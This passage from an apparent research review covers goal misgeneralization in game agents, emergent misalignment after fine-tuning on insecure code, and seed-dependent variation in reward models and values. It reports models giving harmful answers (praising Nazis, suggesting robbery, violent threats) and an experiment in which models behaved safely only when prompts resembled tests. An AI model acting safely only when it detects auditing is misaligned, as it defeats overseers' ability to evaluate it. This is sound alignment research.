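In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. The agent earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. It earned no separate reward for following the partner, although part of its training taught it to predict where the partner was. Its past reward was one of its inputs, so as the penalties accumulated, it had enough information to detect that the partner was wrong.

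An agent's own actions can also create the new situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and the simplest wrong one. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved correctly.

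In a third game, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was still bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to cut fewer. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to grow back after the last one fell, the agent still cut them all down.

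The researchers also tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, without training it further. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The samples fit both a rule of asking for unknown values and a rule of always asking something before answering. The instructions in the prompt favoured the first rule, which gave some indication of which was intended. The examples were clearly ambiguous, but a needless question is very little evidence of what a language model values.

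### A thousand agents that differed in their seed

In most of these experiments, the training data fit more than one goal exactly or almost exactly, but the results do not show variation between training runs. The 2022 conference version of Langosco and colleagues' paper reports that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, so retraining the CoinRun agent would have produced another agent that ran to the right.

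The closest match to the hundred BERTs is *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined the choice between a yellow gem and a red line and first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Because the agent often could not see the line, the 89% figure is weak evidence of a preference for colour.

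They rebuilt the game with small mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in exactly matching colours. This cut the training time on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which here also determined the mazes they trained on.

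Each agent then played 1,000 new levels with two objects to choose from. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while one that moves at random takes about 96, so the researchers could measure competence separately from preference. When the objects were a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, and most remained competent.

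The explanation lies in how computers store colour. Each picture consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line in either the red channel or the green one. Training gives it no reason to use one over the other. The table shows what to expect if an agent uses only one channel and prefers a line to a gem when it can see both.

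| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red line | Yellow gem |
| Green | Yellow gem | Green line |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. When the line is green, the agent detects both objects, goes to the line and appears to choose by shape. It detects the target the same way in both tests.

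Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this idea with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, similar numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. An agent's preference between the two lines predicted its preference between the yellow gem and the red line with an R² of 0.56, so the choice of channel explains a little over half of the variation between agents in the second preference.

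The rest remains unexplained. When the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line and then offered them a yellow line or a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. A red line appears in only one channel, so the agents should all have behaved alike.

The choice of test also affected how much variation was visible. In the first experiment, which used the game's usual textured backgrounds, the agents mostly agreed when the line was red and disagreed when it was green. Testing only the red line would have suggested that the seed hardly mattered. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures contain more of some colours than others, which makes certain channels more useful.

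The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 different choices. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Ten training runs would almost certainly not have produced an agent like it. The researchers measured each preference over 1,000 levels, so Agent-439's was not a fluke of testing, although they were likely to find some oddities because they searched for them among many measurements. They are much less certain about how common such agents are, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

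### Whether these are goals

A sceptic could say that these agents have ordinary perceptual shortcuts and that calling them goals makes them sound more alarming than they are. Shah and colleagues invite this objection by describing image classifiers as having goals. In one of their examples, a classifier had seen wolves only in snowy pictures and so labelled any animal in snow a wolf, which they interpret as a goal of detecting snow. By that standard, almost any shortcut would count as a goal. The colour-channel result strengthens the objection, because an apparent preference turned out to depend largely on how the network detected its target.

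Shah and colleagues reply that the important question is whether the behaviour stays coherent and competent, because a system that keeps its skills can do more damage. It makes no difference to the person harmed whether the mistake began in perception or in motivation.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares how well two hypotheses explain a path through a grid. Under the first, an agent is heading for a particular square. Under the second, a "device" applies a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. The researchers scripted paths to check that the test worked. For a path that led to the goal's old position, the negative log-probabilities were 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, so the path was about eight million (e^15.9) times as probable under the agent hypothesis. A path that wandered after the starting point changed fitted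 the device hypothesis slightly better. The researchers did not apply the test to the agents they had trained, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The maze is better evidence than CoinRun that a trained agent pursued a goal rather than just following a habit. In CoinRun, a program that mostly pressed "right" did nearly as well at getting the moved coin, so the trained agent may have had little more than the same habit and some skill at dodging. In the maze game, the route to the corner is different in every maze, so an agent that reliably gets there must be choosing its moves according to where they lead. That is enough to call the corner its goal in the behavioural sense that both papers use.

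None of these experiments shows that an agent planned ahead or represented its goal explicitly. Langosco and colleagues state that they do not demonstrate the kind of learned search that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. The agents in the games also started from random weights, so they began training with no concept of a coin or why someone might want one. People who think that prior learning determines a model's values can accept all of these results, because these agents had almost no prior learning.

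### From demonstrations to predictions

The coin experiment is still a standard illustration of the problem, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the underlying point as a formal lemma that covers many kinds of training. Like the original demonstrations, the lemma shows that the problem can occur. Other recent work tries to predict which goal an agent will learn.

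*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified version of the cheese game on an open grid. In some levels the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Later, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly, so a developer who stopped training during the second stage would have had an agent that was competent at reaching the corner.

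Their explanation is a trade-off between reward and simplicity. For an idealized learner that has seen n episodes, each candidate policy has a cost of approximately

nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible, and λ measures its complexity. The learner favours the policy with the lowest cost. A simple policy with some regret wins at first, but the first term grows faster than the second, so a more complex policy with less regret eventually overtakes it. The switch comes when n/log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

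In their experiments, estimated complexity rose from about 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. If seeking the corner instead of the cheese lowered average reward by 0.1, the agent would switch to seeking the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the cheese were away from the corner less often, so that the agent lost only 0.01, the switch would take about 250,000 episodes. If the cheese were always in the corner, the agent would lose no reward and never switch. These numbers only illustrate the pattern, because the theory describes an idealized learner and nobody has yet shown how closely ordinary training follows it. Still, they suggest why a few informative levels can be enough in a long training run but not in a short one.

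In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked how an agent's earlier training affects the goals it learns later. They trained 298 maze agents to reach objects with a given shape and colour, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They offered each agent every pair of 24 objects. Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent. But when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had reported for the gem and the line.

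Agents often kept values from the first stage of training after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the current target's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, and all features start at zero and change at the same rate. The table shows this for an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

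| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, which it divides between red and ring. The agent therefore ends up valuing crosses more than rings, even though it trained on rings most recently. If the stages had been reversed, it would prefer rings. The researchers fitted the full model, which lets some features change more easily than others, only to one-stage agents, and it predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained relatively little of the variation.

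This is direct evidence that what an agent learns from a task can depend on its earlier training, at least in small networks. It does not show how much the result varies from run to run, because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed.

Language models have already learned far more when they start a new task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language-model agent in a grid that always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. In another version of the grid, the key was useless but still affected the agent's behaviour. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model having learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to seek keys by training on thousands of games in which they led to reward, whereas the language model may have picked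 up the association from its training text.

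## How language models extend narrow training on values

If fine-tuning data are consistent with several values, what a language model learned in pretraining might make the model more likely to adopt one of them, and researchers might be able to predict which.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known test case. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests. In these data, the assistant always supplies insecure code that the user did not ask for, and never warns the user (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). In one example, the user wants to fetch alerts only from a company's own web addresses, but the assistant's filter contains a dot that matches any character, so an attacker's lookalike address would also pass (reproduced in Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*). After this training,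 GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the data.

### What the insecure code leaves open

At least two policies fit these data. A model could write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become harmful in general. Both policies give the same answers to programming requests, which are the only requests in the data, so a held-out test could not distinguish them.

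Betley and colleagues also ran two control experiments. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the broad effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not have it either, at least on the original test questions. The assistant wrote insecure code in both the original and the educational data, but only the educational data gave it an innocent reason, so the persona account predicts different results.

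The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

The misalignment rate also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious, unless a matched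 control stays near zero.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o worse on all six of their benchmarks, by 13 percentage points on the main one and by 23 on one for deception. Of 12 models with public weights, each tested with two random seeds, only two showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. One of the two was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

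The two consistent cases were both very large models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, training on insecure code also made all four models tested less aligned, and the two whose sizes are public have 235 and 397 billion parameters. But such a large size is probably not strictly necessary, because Li and colleagues got broadly harmful answers from models of 27 to 32 billion parameters after fine-tuning them on insecure code. They fine-tuned all the models' weights, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had trained only a small set of added weights.

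OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained to give bad advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Since both policies fit the data, inductive bias must determine which one the model learns. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared the two on measures of efficiency and stability and found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to a summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026). Efficiency and stability matter because gradient descent tends to end at solutions that small changes to the weights can reach and that further small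 changes do not undo.

In the dispute over counting arguments, nobody had measured how easily training finds each of the goals that fit the data. Soligo and colleagues made a similar measurement, but for two broad patterns of behaviour rather than for goals. Their comparison also shows that a simple solution need not be close to what the designers wanted. The narrow policy may be harder to find because it requires the model to behave one way for code and another way for everything else, and nothing in the data rewards learning that distinction.

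Schreiber and Goldstein's timing results fit this explanation less well. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. If the broad solution is easier to reach, one might expect models to learn it at the start.

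The broad change may begin early but be too small to detect at first, which would reconcile the findings. Schreiber and Goldstein used 720 completions per model in each comparison, so they could have missed a slight early difference. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, misalignment grew gradually as the training loss fell, which also suggests a slow build-up. They also tried various learning schedules, but found no run with clearly better values at an equal or lower loss.

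### Data that contain a cue

If models ignore conditions that don't improve their fit to the training data, they should learn a condition that does. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. A model that is harmful everywhere would fit the conversations badly, so a conditional policy fits the mixed data better. They asked the standard questions either plainly or with an instruction to answer in a template that resembled code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

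| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | Code-like template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when ordinary conversations made up only a tenth of the training data, the broad effect almost disappeared on plain questions. But the models were still broadly harmful whenever a prompt looked like code, even if the question was about something else.

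Another of their datasets shows how widely a model can interpret a cue. In its recipes, the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe, so a model could fit the data by poisoning only fish recipes. After training on a version with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to plain questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when it was asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. The data contained nothing about trips or money, so the model had extended the cue from fish to the sea and the harm from recipes to advice in general.

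The educational control had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when told in the prompt that the task was for educational purposes. The innocent reason in the training data therefore limited the harmful behaviour but did not fully prevent it.

A model's behavior can also depend on cues more superficial than a subject or a stated purpose. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that researchers from IBM and the University of Notre Dame presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train models on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use. If safety auditors write formally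 and ordinary users make typos, such a model could pass an audit and then help a user with the same harmful request.

This result is weaker evidence about underspecification than the fish recipes are. According to IBM Research, the models found the exploit by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more. If following the style earned more reward than refusing every harmful request, the training favoured the bad rule rather than leaving the choice open. The researchers also built the loophole in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cues occur by accident. They did find that models that had learned one exploit discovered others more quickly, and that a model trained on the outputs of a cheating model cheated more.

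### Predicting which questions are affected

Emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others. Li and colleagues tried to predict which ones, using only the original model and the training data. A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer of the network. They averaged the activations of all the training prompts to get a central point c. The distance of a new prompt with activations x from the training data is then

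d(x) = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between x and c, so the distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 requests that people had sent to chatbots, chosen because each could have a harmful answer. Another language model scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 100. In all twelve combinations, prompts farther from the training data in the original model's representations tended to get less harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The original model's representations therefore contain information about where the damage will spread.

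However, the −0.73 is a correlation between group averages. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which cancels out much of the scatter and keeps the trend. If scores scattered independently around a straight line, a correlation of only −0.23 across single prompts would strengthen to about −0.73 after averaging in groups of 20, and distance would explain about a twentieth of the variation between single prompts. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the pattern appears in many layers.

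Distance from the training data could also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. An open-ended request for advice gives a model more room to say something harmful than a request to translate a sentence does. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, which might explain part of the correlation between distance and harmfulness. For the insecure code dataset, distance had no strong relationship with open-endedness but still predicted harmfulness.

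The choice of distance measure matters in at least one case. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance for a version of Google's Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, more distant prompts appeared to get *more* harmful answers. This model's activations nearly all point in the same direction but vary greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly reflected differences in length.

Zhang and colleagues predicted harmfulness scores for individual questions, which is in one way more impressive than the result for distance. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning, and it explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. But their method had to learn from the scores of models that were already misaligned, so a developer could not use it before the first fine-tuning run. They also found a modest correlation between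 the scores after fine-tuning and those of the raw pretrained model, averaging 0.30 on their larger sets of questions. Some of the weak spots may therefore date from before the model's safety training.

These methods have limits when prompts differ only slightly in wording. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changed their meaning. Yet the average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by more than 50 points out of 100 depending on the addition. Each average came from 30 answers, so sampling luck cannot explain such a large range. Distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation. A direction in the activations fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for the added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases.

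### Format, length and shared machinery

The form of the training data can matter as much as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return it, and did the same for the odd aesthetic tastes. They also rewrote the insecure code as answers to people asking for programming advice. The misalignment rate fell for every dataset and model they tried, by 52.5% on average. A developer who looked only at the examples' moral content would not have expected a difference.

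Models fine-tuned on different bad data have been found to converge on nearly the same internal direction, but this may also depend on the data having a similar format. Li and colleagues confirmed the convergence only for such data. In Olmo, a model with public weights, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

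Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found shared parts at a finer level in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model, the misalignment rate fell from 51% to 13% for finance, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine. This is good evidence that different data can act through the same components. But in all three datasets people ask for advice, and Li and colleagues would also expect agreement in that case.

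Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil, and found almost no relationship between distance and harmfulness in the instructed models on average. But the models differed widely. In Olmo the relationship was as strong after the instruction as after fine-tuning, while in Gemma-3 it was reversed. The persona account also doesn't require fine-tuning to act in the same way as an instruction. The result does count against a version of the account in which one character takes over equally in every context, as do Dubiński and colleagues' findings on cues.

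Some apparent regularities come from accidental features of the data. OpenAI had found that just 120 examples of secure code could reverse the misalignment in its insecure-code model, bringing the misalignment rate back to 0%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined reversal more closely by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back.

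They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that good values are a strongly favoured solution to which models readily return. The misalignment itself did not depend on the length difference, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it. They used a single base model and mostly one subject, so their finding does not overturn OpenAI's result with code, but it is a reason to check answer lengths there too.

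### Which values change together

Predicting how much a model will misbehave doesn't tell us how it will misbehave. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They scored each kind by how far fine-tuning had moved the model from its original level (0) towards the worst possible result (1). They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with exactly the same misalignment rate on the eight standard questions. The typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, whereas repeated measurements of one model differed by only 0.07.

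The standard questions can also miss a change. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models could come from the random seed.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for good values, on a larger scale, in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked how training a model on one value changes its adherence to the others. They used four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen.

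They trained each model on one value at a time, by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that express the value. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to raise the probability of the one that better expresses the value, relative to the other. Public preference datasets had enough examples for only 49 of the values, so the main comparison covers 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, or 3,234 combinations for each of the eight pairings of model and method.

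The test used 11,188 dilemmas, each of which forces a choice between two values. Let a be the model's average score for following value v₂ before any training on value v₁, and let a′ be its score afterwards. The generalization score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

If a model scores 0.6 for honesty and training on kindness raises this to 0.8, the training has closed half of the gap to 1, so G is 0.5. If honesty instead falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, so G is −0.25. A G of −1 means that the model never follows the value after training. Each dilemma sets one value against another, so a gain for one usually means a loss for the other. The test therefore measures changes in a model's priorities, and training could hardly raise all 66 values at once.

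To predict these scores, Liu and colleagues collected answers that express each value and answers that go against it. They recorded the original model's activations on both sets and took the average difference to get one vector per value. If two values have similar vectors, training on one should help the other. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45 with the measured scores, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. Comparing text worked much better with examples of conduct than with descriptions, so values with similar descriptions can still lead a model to behave differently.

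No method based on similarity could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might help kindness more than training on kindness helps honesty. Liu and colleagues put the highest possible correlation at 0.89.

They also compared the patterns of similarity between values across the eight pairings of model and training method, and found an average correlation of 0.84. This shows that the models represent the values in similar ways, so two values that are close together in one model tend to be close in another. It does not show that training has the same effect on different models, because the correlation of 0.45 shows that representations are only a limited guide to the outcomes of training.

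The vectors also helped predict other results. Liu and colleagues trained one of the Qwen models on 64 different sets of six values, then tested each trained version by inserting a response that violated its values into the conversation. Models were better at returning to their values when the vectors for those values were similar, with a correlation of 0.43 between similarity and robustness. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relationship with robustness. Sorting a longer list of 266 values by their vectors produced four groups, which roughly concern personal relationships, careful work, the welfare of society, and integrity. These groups matched the measured effects of training better than two earlier classifications did.

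Liu and colleagues' predictions use only the original model and examples of conduct, so their success supports the view that prior learning influences how a model extends ambiguous training. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank, and even the ceiling of 0.89 would account for about four fifths. A better description of what the model already knows might predict more of the variation, and incidental features such as format or length might explain some of the rest. Researchers have to repeat the same training with different seeds to find out how much is due to chance.

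## Whether retraining changes the values a model learns

Researchers could repeat the experiment on the hundred BERTs to study values. They would train a model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, check that the held-out scores match, and then test whether the models' values differ. Nobody has yet done all of this with a large language model, but researchers have done it with reward models and have done parts of it for harmfulness, biases and the ability to generalize.

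### Reward models that agree in testing and disagree in use

A reward model is the closest thing in AI training to a set of preferences in numerical form. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y) such that

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or as the reward for training a language model.

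Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models are underspecified. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. This produced 25 reward models of each size for each task. Held-out accuracy barely varied. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, were 71.4% accurate at predicting which of two summaries people preferred (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% accurate for chatbot replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

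The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers. At every size, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. This disagreement alone proves little, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. The scores that other reward models gave to the chosen answer are better evidence. A reward model tends to score the answer it chooses too high, because errors that raise an answer's score also make it more likely to be chosen. Reward models from the same pretraining run also scored that answer too high, while those from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower. This gap remained at 3 billion parameters. Models from the same pretraining run therefore share errors that models from other runs do not.

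As a language model was trained to earn high scores from a reward model, pairs of reward models agreed less about how to rank its answers. During this training, the language model drifts towards whatever its reward model overrates and away from the kinds of answers that people originally compared. Agreement fell furthest when the penalty for drifting was weak, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run. Ordinary use is enough to expose the differences between reward models, whereas McCoy and colleagues needed a special stress test to expose the differences between their BERTs.

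The random seed used in fine-tuning also has an effect. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that gave substantially different scores to the same answers, although all were built on the same pretrained model, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Comparisons between answers determine only the difference between two scores, so one model could score every answer higher than another model does, by the same amount, without disagreeing about anything. The paper reports substantial variation even after allowing for this.

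### Why averaging helps, and when it fails

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them. Suppose one of five models mistakenly gives a bad answer a score of 3, while the other four give it −1. The average is −0.2, so a decent answer that all five score at 0.5 ranks higher. Under the mistaken model alone, the bad answer would have ranked higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues used groups of five reward models, called ensembles, to choose among a language model's summaries. According to a larger reward model, the chosen summary beat the language model's usual output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model choosing, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs.

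The ensembles failed when their members made the same mistake. After training on an ensemble that scored helpfulness, a chatbot wrote about half of its answers as lists, and three of the five members had the same effect when used alone. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for lists. Training on another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Training on a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once the language model has moved far from the original data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

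A larger ensemble would not help with an error that all its models share. Suppose each model's score equals the true value plus a shared error b and an independent error with standard deviation σ. Averaging k models reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to σ/√k but leaves b unchanged. If b = 0.5 and σ = 1, going from one model to a hundred cuts that standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, while the shared error stays at 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as an ensemble grows, a language model trained on it converges on the behaviour that best suits the average reward, including any bias in that reward.

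Some shared errors may come from the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour systematically different values, even when trained on the same preference data. Mixing model families might therefore make an ensemble more diverse, though its members would still learn from the same human comparisons.

### Stereotypes and harmfulness

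The earliest tests of whether changing the random seed changes a value-like trait in language models looked at gender stereotypes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) followed up the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues by fine-tuning BERT on a pronoun task, 25 times from each of five pretraining runs. The correlation between a model's stereotyping and the real share of women in each profession averaged 0.37 for one pretraining run and 0.57 for another. Averaging over 25 runs removes most of the random variation from fine-tuning, so the difference probably comes from pretraining.

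In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers weakens a chatbot's refusals. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets with five seeds each. They scored each model's harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every case, but by an amount that depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the scores of five copies of the Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

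Part of that range is due to chance, because this test sampled the models' words partly at random. If chance decided each of the 440 answers independently, a model's score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the highest and lowest scores of five equally harmful models would typically differ by about 5. The observed difference of 9 points is larger, but it is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. Some spread remained when the sampling was not random, and only the seed can explain that. The seed therefore affected how much safety these models lost, though all of them lost some.

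Other results also suggest that fine-tuning seeds have modest effects. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that when models were trained on opinions, their agreement scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 across three seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models and found that the pattern of which harmful requests a model refused correlated at 0.984 between safety-training seeds, but at only 0.811 between pretraining seeds.

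### Emergent misalignment under different training settings

Emergent misalignment is a natural test case because the training data fit both a narrow policy and a broadly harmful one. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post for the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) suggested that models become broadly harmful because of a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Developers often train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of adjusting all of a model's weights. The adapter's size depends on a number called its rank. A tiny adapter can learn very little, while a large one might learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. An adapter of intermediate size might lack the capacity to learn the new skill, so training would amplify a malicious persona that the model already has.

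Cundy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds at each. On average, misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. At that rate, a thousand answers would contain about 20 misaligned ones, and chance alone would typically shift that count by four or five, so small differences between runs are hard to distinguish from noise. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, and Li and colleagues later produced it by training all of a model's weights, so small adapters can't be the whole explanation.

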